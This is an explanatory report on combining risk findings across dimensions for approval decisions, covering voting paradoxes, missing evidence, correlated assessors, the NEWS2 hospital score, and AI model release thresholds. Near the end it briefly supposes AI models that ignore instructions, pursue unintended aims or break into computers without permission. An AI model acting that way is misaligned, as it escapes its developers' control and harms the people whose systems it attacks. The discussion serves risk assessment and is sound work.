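A majority of assessors can correct one assessor's mistake because they are all answering the same question, but each dimension covers a different question. If a component is found to steal passwords, its narrow access and well-documented origin don't cast doubt on that finding, so they shouldn't outvote it. Requiring every dimension to pass would solve this, but then a single failure would block approval and the decision would no longer be a majority vote.

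### Three assessors who all refuse

Voting makes more sense when several assessors judge the same dimensions. But it can still go wrong if the verdict depends on more than one of them. Suppose that the registry approves a component only if it passes on access, origin and behaviour, and that three assessors each judge all three:

| | Access | Origin | Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
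| Assessor 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse |
| Assessor 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

If the assessors vote on each dimension, the component passes all three and the registry approves it, but if they vote on the verdict, they vote unanimously to refuse it. With ten assessors and ten dimensions, a component could pass every dimension by nine votes to one even though all ten assessors wanted to refuse it.

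The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out around 1990 that courts face this problem. *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) describes a version with three jurors. The accused is guilty only if two claims are both true. One juror believes only the first claim, another believes only the second, and the last believes both. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but two of the three jurors find the accused not guilty.

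In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing how judgements are counted can't entirely remove the conflict. Suppose a rule accepts every consistent set of judgements from the assessors, treats all assessors alike, and decides every statement by the same standard, using only the judgements on that statement. If the verdict depends on two or more dimensions, the rule can't always give a complete and consistent result.

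A case with three assessors shows why. They all pass the component on behaviour. One fails it on access, another fails it on origin, and the last passes it on both. Exactly two assessors support each of these statements:

- the component passes on access;
- the component passes on origin;
- the registry should not approve the component.

Each statement has the same number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them means refusing a component that passes everything, while rejecting them means approving one that fails on access and origin.

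Camps and colleagues explain that Condorcet's cycle is the same kind of problem. Its statements have the form "P is worse than Q", and they are logically linked because a ranking can't go round in a circle. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, proves a theorem that covers both this problem and Arrow's.

An approval body can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can vote on each dimension and derive the verdict from the results, without counting votes on the verdict itself. Or it can vote only on the verdict, but that leaves the dimensions undecided, so the registry can't tell the developer what to fix.

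Camps and colleagues propose a compromise that starts from the share of assessors who support each statement. If several statements together imply another, the implied statement gets at least as much support as the least-supported of them. In the registry's example, all the assessors support refusal and two thirds support each pass. Refusal, together with passes on origin and behaviour, implies a fail on access, so that fail also gets two thirds and ties with the pass on access. The same happens on the other two dimensions. Under this method, the registry would refuse the component and leave all three dimensions undecided, which is sensible because they need to be looked at again.

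### Which vote is more accurate?

The accuracy of each vote depends on the assessors' errors. Suppose that each assessor judges each dimension correctly 90% of the time, and that all errors are independent. For a component that is either sound or has a fault on exactly one dimension, the error rates are:

| Method | Sound components refused | Faulty components approved |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 27.1% | 8.1% |
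| Three assessors vote on the verdict | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Three assessors vote on each dimension | 8.2% | 2.6% |

When assessors vote on each dimension, they refuse far fewer sound components, because the other two can correct one assessor's mistake before it affects the verdict. They also approve slightly more faulty ones. With the registry's usual losses (100 for a faulty component approved, 10 for a sound one refused), voting on each dimension is better unless more than about 56% of the components are faulty.

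The difference between voting on the verdict and voting on each dimension grows with the number of dimensions. With seven, an assessor who is 90% accurate on each would approve a sound component only 48% of the time. Adding assessors makes a wrong refusal more likely if they vote on the verdict, because each is right less than half the time, but makes the result more reliable if they vote on each dimension.

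In the example, the unanimous refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because each assessor refuses for a reason that the other two reject. If 10% of components have a fault on any given dimension, two passes and one fail reduce the chance of a fault there to about 1.2%. The chance of at least one fault across the three dimensions is then about 3.6%. This is below the registry's break-even point of 1 in 11 (about 9%), so approving the component is reasonable.

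The calculation assumes that a fail is equally likely to be a mistake whatever the reason for it. But if assessor 3 has a log of the component sending passwords to a stranger, the other two probably missed something, and their votes shouldn't override that evidence. The assessors should therefore share their evidence before they vote, although SSVC's pilot suggests that discussion won't settle every disagreement.

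### Higher quotas

An approval body can also require more than a simple majority on each dimension. Suppose nine assessors judge three dimensions, again with 90% accuracy and independent errors. The table shows how few assessors might support approval when a component just meets the quota on all three dimensions, and how often sound components pass:

| Passes required on each dimension | Fewest assessors who would approve | Sound components approved |
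|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 6 of 9 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 84.9% |
| 8 of 9 | 6 | 46.5% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 5.8% |

With a quota of seven, at most two assessors can fail an approved component on each dimension. Even if these are six different people, the other three pass it on everything. With a quota of six, three assessors can fail it on each dimension. These could be nine different people, so the registry could approve a component that all nine assessors want to refuse.

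If assessors vote on each of k dimensions and every dimension must pass, a quota of more than (k − 1)/k of the assessors ensures that at least one assessor supports any overall approval. With ten dimensions, the quota must be more than 90%. If the vote must be unanimous, voting on each dimension and voting on the verdict always give the same result, but a single mistaken objection is then enough for a refusal.

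High quotas seem hard to justify when errors are independent, because a simple majority of nine assessors already approves only about 0.1% of components with one fault. They make more sense if most assessors are likely to miss the same problem. The registry could set a separate quota for each dimension, such as eight passes on behaviour but only five on access.

### When to vote

Voting by dimension is best suited to making a shortlist, where a mistake delays an examination but doesn't approve anything. *Perspectives on risk prioritization of data center vulnerabilities using rank aggregation* (Grisci, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) describes data centres that find more software flaws than they have time to fix, so they have to deal with some first and keep the others on the list.

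Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure that also works when there are cycles. It ranks the candidates by pairwise majority if that gives a consistent ranking. Otherwise, it selects the candidate that beats every other. If there is none, it narrows the list to the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it, and the decision-maker chooses within that group according to what matters most. In the benchmark of seven machine-learning methods, 40 of the 80 datasets had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single winner. In 18 of the other 19, the procedure still shortened the list.

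Another option is to accept a partial ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compares methods for training neural networks on performance and speed. It ranks one method above another only when the first dominates the second, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The registry could similarly shortlist every component that no other component dominates, though with many dimensions the shortlist would be long.

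Even for a shortlist, the registry should apply its behaviour gate first. Pairwise majority ranks scores of (1,1,0) as worse than (0,0,3), so the component that steals passwords would come after one with two slight concerns.

Voting is suitable when assessors have seen the same evidence, are about equally qualified, and still disagree, for example about whether an unexplained network request is level 1 or level 2. The registry can then use the median of their levels, which requires only an ordinal scale and doesn't change if one assessor exaggerates. If only one of them is an expert on malicious code, the others shouldn't outvote that person on behaviour.

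The approval body should decide what the assessors vote on before it sees any votes. Otherwise, in a case like the one with three refusals, whoever chairs the meeting can determine the result by choosing the procedure. Assessors can also vote tactically. If assessor 1 expects to lose the vote on access, they can also fail the component on origin, where assessor 2 has already failed it, to get it refused. Asking for written reasons with each fail makes tactical voting harder.

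## How should missing evidence, measurement error and dependence be handled?

Every rule so far needs a level on every dimension, but the registry sometimes doesn't have one. Suppose a component has narrow access and a well-known author, but the test server crashed before anyone could observe the component's behaviour. If the registry's software stores the missing level as 0, the profile becomes (0,0,0) and the component gets full approval, even if it steals passwords.

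Leaving the cell blank can be just as bad. A blank is neither 2 nor 3, so the last rule in the registry's table, "otherwise, approve", approves the component. A safer last rule would approve a component only if every level is 0 or 1. A component with a blank cell would then have no outcome, and somebody would notice.

### Assuming the worst

The simplest remedy is to treat a missing level as a 3. Similarly, when a vendor withholds details of a flaw, analysts at the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, score the worst case. A flaw with no details at all gets 10.0, the maximum. This gives vendors a reason to publish more. But someone who sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects a severe flaw or missing information, so the record should show which levels are assumptions.

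An approval body's main loss comes from refusing sound candidates. Suppose 200 components arrive untested each week and 4 of them are harmful. With the registry's usual losses (100 for approving a harmful component, 10 for refusing a useful one), approving all 200 loses 400 and refusing them all loses 1,960. If a reliable test adds a loss of 1 per component, holding and testing them all loses 200. But holding delays the 196 useful components, and the delay grows if the registry has too few testers.

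The problem gets worse with more dimensions, just as false refusals add up across gates. If each of ten levels is missing 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of candidates lack at least one.

Reviewers will also adapt to how their answers are used. If "unknown" triggers an automatic refusal, a reviewer who thinks a component is probably fine has a reason to write 0 instead. The registry then lacks both the component's actual level and any record that the reviewer was unsure. It can reduce this temptation by having "unknown" trigger a test instead, and by asking reviewers to name the evidence behind each 0.

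Assuming the worst on a single dimension can be manageable if the others are known. Bitsight's *Do We Need Yet Another Vulnerability Scoring System?* applied CISA's table to public data that didn't show how important the affected systems were. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, assumed they were all critical. Even so, only 0.52% of the flaws were rated "Act", the most urgent category, and 21.9% were rated "Attend", the next most urgent.

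### SSVC's defaults

SSVC, the set of rule tables for software flaws, deliberately has no "unknown" level. Spring and colleagues argue that whoever writes the table would have to choose an outcome for "unknown", and could hide an assumption in that choice. They prefer a named default that rests on historical evidence and that others can challenge. For organisations that install patches, they suggest:

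| Dimension | Default |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, if adequate searches found nothing |
| Exposure to attackers | Open |
| Automatable | Yes |
| Impact on safety | "Major" in 2021, "marginal" in the current guidance |
| Impact on the mission | Support for essential functions is crippled |

Both the 2021 report and the current guidance, CERT/CC's *Data Operations*, conclude that these defaults lead to a "scheduled" patch, which waits for regular maintenance and is the second-lowest of four priorities. So a total lack of information does not lead to the most urgent outcome, even though several defaults are pessimistic.

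This seems sensible for patches. Putting every poorly understood flaw at the front of the queue would delay fixes for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and a scheduled patch still gets installed eventually. But a candidate that an approval body passes on a default may never be reviewed again, so the body's nearest equivalent of "scheduled" is a hold.

The default for exploitation, "none", also isn't really a default for cases when nobody has searched, because it means that somebody searched and found nothing. The registry should likewise distinguish tests that found no problems from tests that were never run.

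Old evidence is also partly missing evidence, because a registry that approved a component two years ago has evidence only of how the component behaved then. Spring and colleagues suggest checking for exploitation of a flaw every day, for changes in its usefulness to attackers every six months, and for its impact on public safety every year.

### Keeping the unknown open

The registry could instead add "unknown" as a fifth level. This makes the policy explicit, but with three dimensions the table grows from 64 rows to 125, and somebody has to choose outcomes for the 61 new rows.

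Listing the levels that are still possible takes less work, and SSVC's notation for sharing partial information allows this. SSVC rates a flaw's usefulness to attackers as "laborious", "efficient" or "super effective". An analyst who knows that each successful attack would gain little, but not whether attackers can automate it, reports "laborious or efficient". Unlike "unknown", this rules out the worst level, "super effective".

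The registry can then look up every profile that remains possible. If access is unknown and the other levels are 0 and 3, the outcome is "refuse" at every access level, so the registry doesn't need to find out which one applies. Of the 48 profiles with exactly one unknown level, 20 have only one possible outcome in the registry's table. Behaviour is known in all 20, because when it is unknown, refusal is always possible but never certain.

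For a set of gates, the logician Stephen Kleene's *three-valued logic* gives a shortcut. Each gate can be passed, failed or unknown, and the combined result follows two rules:

- if any gate fails, the whole set fails, whatever the unknown gates would have shown;
- if no gate fails but at least one is unknown, the whole set is unknown.

| Access | Origin | Behaviour | All three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
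| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pass | Fail | Unknown | Fail |

When gates lead to different outcomes, a failed gate sets the least restrictive outcome allowed. A component with an unverified author and no behaviour test must at least be held, and possibly refused. The registry can hold it immediately and run the test during the hold.

Three-valued logic can miss conclusions that you would find by looking up every possible profile. Suppose one rule holds a component if A is at least 2 and O is 3, and another holds it if A is at most 1 and O is 3. If O is 3 and A is unknown, both rules come out as unknown, and so does their combination. But one of the rules must apply whatever A is, so the component has to be held.

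Somebody has to decide what happens to a component whose result is "unknown". The way database software handles missing results often determines this by accident. A query in SQL, the standard database language, returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so a search for components that fail the behaviour gate skips the untested ones, as does a search for components that pass it. If the registry refuses the components found by the first search and approves the rest, it approves every untested component.

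### Estimating the missing level

The remaining option is to estimate how likely each level is. If p is the chance that an untested component is harmful, approving it has an expected loss of 100p and refusing it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). A reliable test that costs 1 is therefore worth running if p is between 1% and 90%. Estimating the probabilities keeps the uncertainty in the calculation, whereas filling in the most common level would treat a 5% chance of harm as zero.

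When a component's test fails to produce a result, assessors have to estimate its risk from other components whose tests also failed to produce one, not from those whose tests succeeded. Malicious code can detect that it is being tested and crash the server, so a missing result may itself be a warning sign.

Some systems leave a missing source out of the calculation. In *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this with a stricter treatment in simulations of a robot handing objects to people. The robot's system adds up support from the spoken command, the geometry of the scene, and the risk along the robot's path. Geometry and risk share scene data, so they form a group, and under the stricter treatment a group with a missing member contributes nothing. The average error rate among the actions the system let through was 8.6% under the stricter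 treatment and 18.8% when missing sources were left out.

These figures come from constructed inputs and one way of scoring confidence. Before its final checks, the system also did worse than a simpler method when a source was missing or invalid. Still, the comparison shows that how a system handles missing data can matter as much as its formula.

### Close to the line

Even a known level or score may be slightly wrong, and near a cut-off a small error can change the outcome. For example, Spring and colleagues give a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 a 40% chance of really belonging above the 9.0 threshold for "critical". If true scores slightly above and slightly below 8.9 are equally common, that figure implies errors with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

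If the errors were bell-shaped and only as large as the average gap of 0.13 points NIST found between the formula and expert opinion, the chance would be about 27%. But this estimate covers only errors in the formula, and an analyst who chooses the wrong inputs can be much further off.

One response is to put a margin around the cut-off. Suppose that treating a critical flaw as high is ten times as bad as the opposite mistake. By the break-even formula used for weather warnings, an organisation should treat a flaw as critical if there is at least a 1 in 11 chance that it is. With a standard deviation of 0.4, this lowers the cut-off from 9.0 to about 8.5.

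A margin makes the more harmful kind of mistake less common, but a tiny difference in score can still change the outcome at the new cut-off. With a *middle zone*, cases close to the cut-off go to a reviewer, so a tiny difference can move a case from an automatic decision to review, but not from approval to rejection. A wider zone requires more reviewers.

The size of the zone can also depend on the amount of evidence. Suppose the registry will approve a component only if it contacts an unknown server in fewer than 2% of runs. The registry runs the component many times and uses the result to calculate a lower and an upper limit for the true rate. If the true rate were above the upper limit, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few contacts, and if it were below the lower limit, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so many. The registry approves the component if the upper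 limit is below 2%, refuses it if the lower limit is above 2%, and otherwise runs more tests.

| Runs with contact | Observed rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | Approve |
| 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.2% | 3.1% | Test more |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% | 8.3% | Refuse |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | Test more |

A rule based only on the observed rate would approve the component with 2 contacts in 200 runs. It would also treat 0 contacts in 100 runs the same as 0 in 200, although it takes at least 149 clean runs to rule out a rate of 2%. With no runs, the upper limit is 100%, so using the upper limit to decide means assuming the worst when there is no data.

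The limits account for chance, but not for a badly designed test. If the component waits a month before contacting the server, a thousand runs shorter than that will all miss the contact.

The registry can't add or subtract 0.5 from an ordinal level, but it can check whether a rating error would change the outcome by looking up the neighbouring rows in its table. A one-level mistake on one dimension would change the outcome for 42 of the table's 64 profiles. Reviewing all of these would be too much work, so a second reviewer should look only at those where the first was unsure between two levels that lead to different outcomes.

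### Three meanings of "independent"

People who combine risk findings often say that the dimensions are independent. They can mean any of three things:

- *Separate reporting*: different people or tests report the levels.
- *Statistical independence*: one level, or the error in it, gives no information about another.
- *No interaction*: the harm from a level on one dimension doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

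None of these guarantees the other two. Two reviewers can write separate reports from the same log file. Broad access and bad behaviour might be statistically unrelated across all submissions and still do far more damage together than apart. (A weighted score needs preferential independence, which is a condition on trade-offs and is closest to the absence of interaction.)

### Counting the same evidence twice

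Suppose a developer has scrambled a component's code so that nobody can read it. The reviewer for origin gives it level 2 because the developer seems to be hiding something. The reviewer for behaviour also gives it level 2, because the code might contain something harmful. In the registry's points table, these levels add 12 and 20 points, and the total of 32 leads to a hold. If only behaviour counted, the component would score 20 and get restricted access. A worst-of rule would give it level 2 either way, because a second level 2 doesn't change the worst level.

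Counting the scrambled code twice can be right, since it may raise two separate concerns. The registry can ask each reviewer what level they would have given without the code. If both would have given a 0, the registry has one piece of evidence and should decide how much weight to give it.

A rule for combining readings needs the source of each reading as well as its value. Jin and colleagues point out that two identical readings may come from two cameras or from one image that the system processed twice. A rule that receives only the values gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

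One method groups readings that share an origin, takes the lowest support for each option within each group, and adds those values across groups. For example, suppose a model evaluates one camera image twice, giving an action support scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and gives it 0.6 based on an image from a second camera. Adding all three scores gives 2.1, while the method gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Evaluating the first image again can never raise that total.

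In 2,400 of the simulated handovers, all three sources supported the same wrong action with high confidence. The system's last check requires support from three separate groups when agreement is this strong. Geometry and risk share an origin, so they counted as one group, and the system referred these cases to a human for confirmation. Without the check, the system would have allowed all 2,400 errors.

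This success is partly built into the design. The simulation never has more than two groups, so confident agreement on the right action would also go to a human. The more useful result is that grouping still helped after the researchers removed these cases, cutting the average error rate among admitted actions from 12.5% to 6.9%.

Grouping made little difference on recordings of real robots. With one model, the grouped method approved 47 of 60 correct actions and simple counting approved 48, and neither approved a wrong one. Grouping too much can also lower accuracy. On a handwriting task with six descriptions of each digit, treating all six as one source lowered accuracy by 63 percentage points for one model and by 7 for another.

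### Assessors who make the same mistakes

Assessors can work from separate evidence and still share a blind spot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information about its average error rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

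independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

Hossain and colleagues stress that this figure doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. Diversity is worth less if it comes from weaker judges. Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the figure to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

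*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even a rule requiring unanimity would accept the wrong answer on those items. The very low error rates calculated earlier for nine voting assessors therefore hold only if the assessors' errors are independent.

An approval body can measure shared mistakes by giving its assessors cases with known answers. If the assessors tend to fail on the same cases, the body should look for a different kind of check. Training another copy of a model from a different random starting point hardly helps. In Hossain and colleagues' test, it added only 0.11 to the number of effective judges.

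### Moderate levels that are dangerous together

Suppose access level 2 means that a component can read the user's documents, and behaviour level 2 means that it sends data to an unknown server. A component that can read documents but sends nothing may be fine. One that sends data but can't read anything private needs a restriction. A component that does both may be sending the user's documents to the unknown server, so the registry should refuse it.

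The points table gives 8 points to (2,0,0), 20 to (0,0,2) and 28 to (2,0,2). The first score leads to approval and the other two lead to restricted access, so the table doesn't account for the danger of the combination.

A rule table can include it directly. Under its current table, the registry already refuses every component with level 2 on behaviour, which is stricter than necessary here. It could change the first rule to "refuse if B is 3, or if A and B are both at least 2", and restrict the remaining components with level 2 on behaviour unless their origin requires a hold. This would affect only eight profiles.

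A score can include the combination through a *product term*. For example, the registry could multiply the points for access by the points for behaviour and add 0.15 times the result. The term is 0 if either dimension is at level 0, so it doesn't affect components with a single problem. A component at (2,0,2) now scores 28 + 0.15 × 8 × 20 = 52, which is enough for refusal. But the term also raises (3,0,1) from 25 to 40 points, so the registry would hold this component to verify its origin even though nobody doubts it.

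Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, instead uses multipliers in a scoring system for AI agents that his company publishes. Each dangerous pair of properties has a name and a multiplier of at least 1, so a combination can never lower the score. Together, the multipliers can at most double it. The system also records which pairs raised the score, so an auditor can question them one by one. In the registry's case, doubling would raise the score for (2,0,2) from 28 to 56 and lead to refusal, but it could never lead to refusal for a combination that starts below 25.

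The *Choquet integral*, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives a weight to every set of dimensions as well as to each single one. A larger set never weighs less than a smaller set inside it, and all the dimensions together weigh 1. If v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ v₃ are the values of a profile in ascending order, the integral is

v₁ × 1 + (v₂ − v₁) × (weight of the two worst dimensions together) + (v₃ − v₂) × (weight of the worst dimension).

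The registry assigns the four levels values of 0, 10, 40 and 100, so (2,0,2) becomes (40,0,40). The two 40s are for access, which has a weight of 0.2, and behaviour, which has a weight of 0.5. If the pair's weight is the sum of these, 0.7, the integral is 40 × 0.7 = 28, the same as the weighted score. If the registry raises the pair's weight to 1 because the combination is so dangerous, the integral rises to 40.

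That is still below the 50 points needed for refusal, and no choice of weights would raise it to 50, because the integral never exceeds the highest single value. The registry would have to lower the cut-off for refusal to 40. The four example profiles would still get their required actions, and (3,0,1) would score 28 and keep its restriction.

The method assumes that a value of 40 is equally bad on every dimension, which someone has to justify. The number of weights it needs, not counting the fixed total, also grows quickly, from 6 for three dimensions to 1,022 for ten. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces the 1,022 to 54, but that is still a lot to ask of reviewers who may have just one dangerous combination in mind, which they could write as a single row in a rule table.

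## How do working approval schemes combine their dimensions, and what has been found?

Working schemes usually mix these methods. Of the four below, organisations use only the first two for real decisions, and only the first seems to have been tested against what later happened to people.

| Scheme | What it reports | How it combines the results | Tested on outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Early Warning Score, for hospital patients | Points for vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure | Adds the points, but one very abnormal sign also triggers a review | Yes |
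| Release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, for AI models | A finding for each type of risk | Compares each finding with its own threshold | Apparently not |
| Systemic Risk Index, for AI models | Scores on safety tests | Averages all the scores, or only the lowest score on each question | No, a 2026 proposal |
| ADMITBench, for AI advice to industrial plants | Results of five checks and a usefulness score | Gives no total if any check fails | No, a 2026 proposal |

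### One very abnormal vital sign

Hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to determine how urgently a patient needs attention. It turns several separate findings into one action, though it isn't strictly an approval scheme.

Hospitals in England have to use the current version, NEWS2, for adults. According to the Royal College of Physicians (2017), which publishes it, staff give 0 to 3 points to each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The further a sign is from normal, the more points it gets. Patients who need extra oxygen get another 2 points. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets out the responses:

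| Result | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 4 | Low | Ward staff respond |
| A 3 on any one sign | Low to medium | Ward staff respond urgently |
| Total of 5 or 6 | Medium | Urgent response |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Urgent or emergency response, with critical care skills |

When a patient scores 3 on any one vital sign, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) also requires nurses to check the vital signs at least every hour and the medical team to review the patient.

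So NEWS is a sum with a gate added, and a patient who scores 3 on any one sign fails the gate and gets a review. The gate matters only at totals of 3 and 4, because a patient with 5 points would get an urgent review anyway. These totals leave room for at most one point beyond the 3, so the gate affects only patients with one very abnormal sign, at most one slightly abnormal one, and no extra oxygen.

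For example, a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 88 and no other problem scores 3. So does a patient with an oxygen saturation of 95%, a pulse of 100 and a temperature of 38.5°C, each of which adds 1 point. Their totals are the same, just as (3,0,0) and (1,1,1) have the same total in the registry, but only the first patient sets off the extra trigger. The trigger doesn't distinguish low blood pressure from a low temperature, but the chart shows the points for each sign, so the doctor can see which one caused the alert.

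### Is the extra trigger worth the work?

The group that developed NEWS added the single-sign trigger by consensus. In 2015, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested this trigger on 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth (*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*). They checked whether patients died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours.

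At the same total, patients with a 3 on one sign did somewhat worse than patients without one, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The total mattered more. Patients with a total of 3 from one sign had about a quarter the odds of a bad outcome of patients with a total of 5, and patients with a total of 4 that included a 3 had about half the odds. The official rules still call for a doctor in all three cases.

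Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined 100,362 admissions to a Birmingham hospital. They mainly used each patient's first score of the day and checked whether the patient died or was admitted to intensive care within 24 hours. They left out patients for whom doctors had decided against resuscitation.

The most recent of these tests, *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025), covered 511 frail patients, with a median age of 85, in three Belgian hospitals. It used a much broader definition of a bad outcome. Besides death and transfer to intensive care, it included an unexpected move to palliative care and urgent treatment, such as antibiotics or oxygen, within 12 hours.

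| Study | Alerts: total of 5 or more → with the extra trigger | Bad outcomes flagged | Extra alerts for each extra outcome flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 220 → 307 a day | 2.99 → 3.08 a day | Roughly 1,000 |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 → 21,833 | 268 → 288 of 580 | About 400 |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 523 → 879 | 30.3% → 35.7% of the observations made shortly before an event | About 10 |

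The last column follows from the published figures. Its values differ so much between studies mainly because the Belgian events were far more common and usually less serious (317 of the 348 were urgent treatment). The studies also counted alerts differently. But in all of them, the extra trigger increased alerts by at least 40% and flagged outcomes by a much smaller percentage.

Pankhurst and colleagues judged the workload by assuming that each response takes an hour. The extra trigger in Birmingham would then use about 400 hours of clinical time for each additional outcome flagged. If an early visit prevented one in ten of the flagged bad outcomes, the figure would be about 4,000 hours for each one prevented.

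A hospital willing to do more work could instead lower the cut-off from 5 to 4. In Birmingham, this would have flagged 50 more outcomes with 12,691 more alerts, or about 250 extra alerts per extra outcome. That ratio looks better than the single-sign trigger's, but 20 and 50 outcomes are too few for a firm comparison.

In the Birmingham data, one very abnormal sign also appears to be a real but fairly weak warning. About 0.25% of the alerts that came only from the extra trigger preceded a bad outcome. This was twice the rate among the remaining patients with totals below 5, but far below the 1.9% among patients with totals of 5 or more.

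The Portsmouth study may underestimate the danger of a single extreme sign, as Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge. Staff there could call for help whenever they were worried. One extreme sign is more likely to worry them than several mild ones, and its cause is often easier to treat. Some patients may therefore have done well because staff noticed the sign and acted.

### Keeping the bad sign visible at a lower cost

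A 3 on one vital sign doesn't seem to justify an urgent call to a doctor when everything else is normal. Jarvis and colleagues suggest setting more extreme limits for individual signs. Alternatively, nurses could still monitor patients with a single 3 more often, but not call a doctor for that reason alone.

Baeyens and colleagues recommend something similar with their own score for frail older patients. A total of 5 would trigger an alert, while a 3 on any one sign would have nurses immediately recheck all the signs. This seems a sensible compromise, because rechecking takes minutes and can rule out a passing abnormality or a bad reading.

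Staff already pay attention to single vital signs. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied evenings and weekends in a Nottingham respiratory unit, where experienced nurses decide which alerts to pass on to a doctor. When the total score was 3, staff arranged an urgent medical review after 2.8% of observations with one very abnormal sign, compared with 0.4% of the others.

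Still, totals of 3 and 4 that included a very abnormal sign led to such a review in only 23 of 594 cases. So the workload estimates, which assume a response to every alert, are probably too high for hospitals where nurses filter the alerts. The study shows what staff found alarming, but not whether they picked the right patients.

In its guidance on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the English health-standards body NICE treats a score of 3 on a single sign as a red flag. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that a 2022 report by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges did not support routinely escalating care because of one such score. NICE's committee kept the red flag "despite the lack of evidence", relying on clinical experience.

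In NICE's flow chart, a clinician first decides whether the infection is the likely cause of the score of 3. If it is, the patient moves up at least one risk level. The clinician's decision uses information that the points don't contain, since a low oxygen saturation might come from a long-standing lung disease instead.

Systematic reviews and randomised trials have not found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores, according to *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025). Relying on single signs instead isn't clearly better. In *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (2020), a study of 1,586 emergency patients, the single-sign system and every NEWS2 cut-off predicted deaths and intensive care admissions poorly.

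### Separate thresholds for AI models

To decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, and with what restrictions, OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for each type of risk and don't add the findings into one total.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It released the model anyway but limited access to the strongest cyber functions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. Its system card, the developer's report of the model's test results, gives separate findings on chemical and biological weapons, the model's ability to do AI research, and misalignment, which means pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

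With separate thresholds, the developer knows which type of risk led to the decision and can choose a remedy for it. Under a worst-of rule, a Critical rating for cybersecurity would make the whole model Critical, and users might lose access even for unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

A model that crosses several thresholds can also get a remedy for each, whereas in the registry's table a hold could hide the need for a restriction.

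A targeted remedy works only if the developer can separate the dangerous function from the rest. For example, the developer can block requests for help with a cyberattack and still let the model write letters. If the model tends to ignore its instructions, there is no single function to switch off, and the developer may have to delay the release or restrict everything the model can do unsupervised.

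The two releases show that developers can apply separate thresholds, but not that the thresholds are set at the right levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released Astra without the restriction or withheld it. No published study seems to compare these thresholds with another way of combining the same findings.

### Risks that are acceptable only one at a time

Like other gates, separate thresholds can miss a dangerous combination of moderate risks. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it tries to break into a computer without permission in fewer than 1% of tasks and fewer than half of those attempts succeed.

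| Model | Tasks with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Tasks with a successful break-in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below both limits | Almost 1% | Almost 50% | Almost 1 in 200 | Release |
| Above one limit | 2% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | Refuse |

These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever one finding describes what a model can do and another describes what it tends to do. The developer in the example would release a model that breaks into computers almost 25 times as often as the one it rejects. The developer could avoid this by setting a limit on successful break-ins, or by adding a row for this combination of findings to a rule table.

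Risks can also add up without affecting each other. If four independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%. A developer that accepts up to 1% for each risk may not be willing to accept 3.9% overall.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale:

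- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
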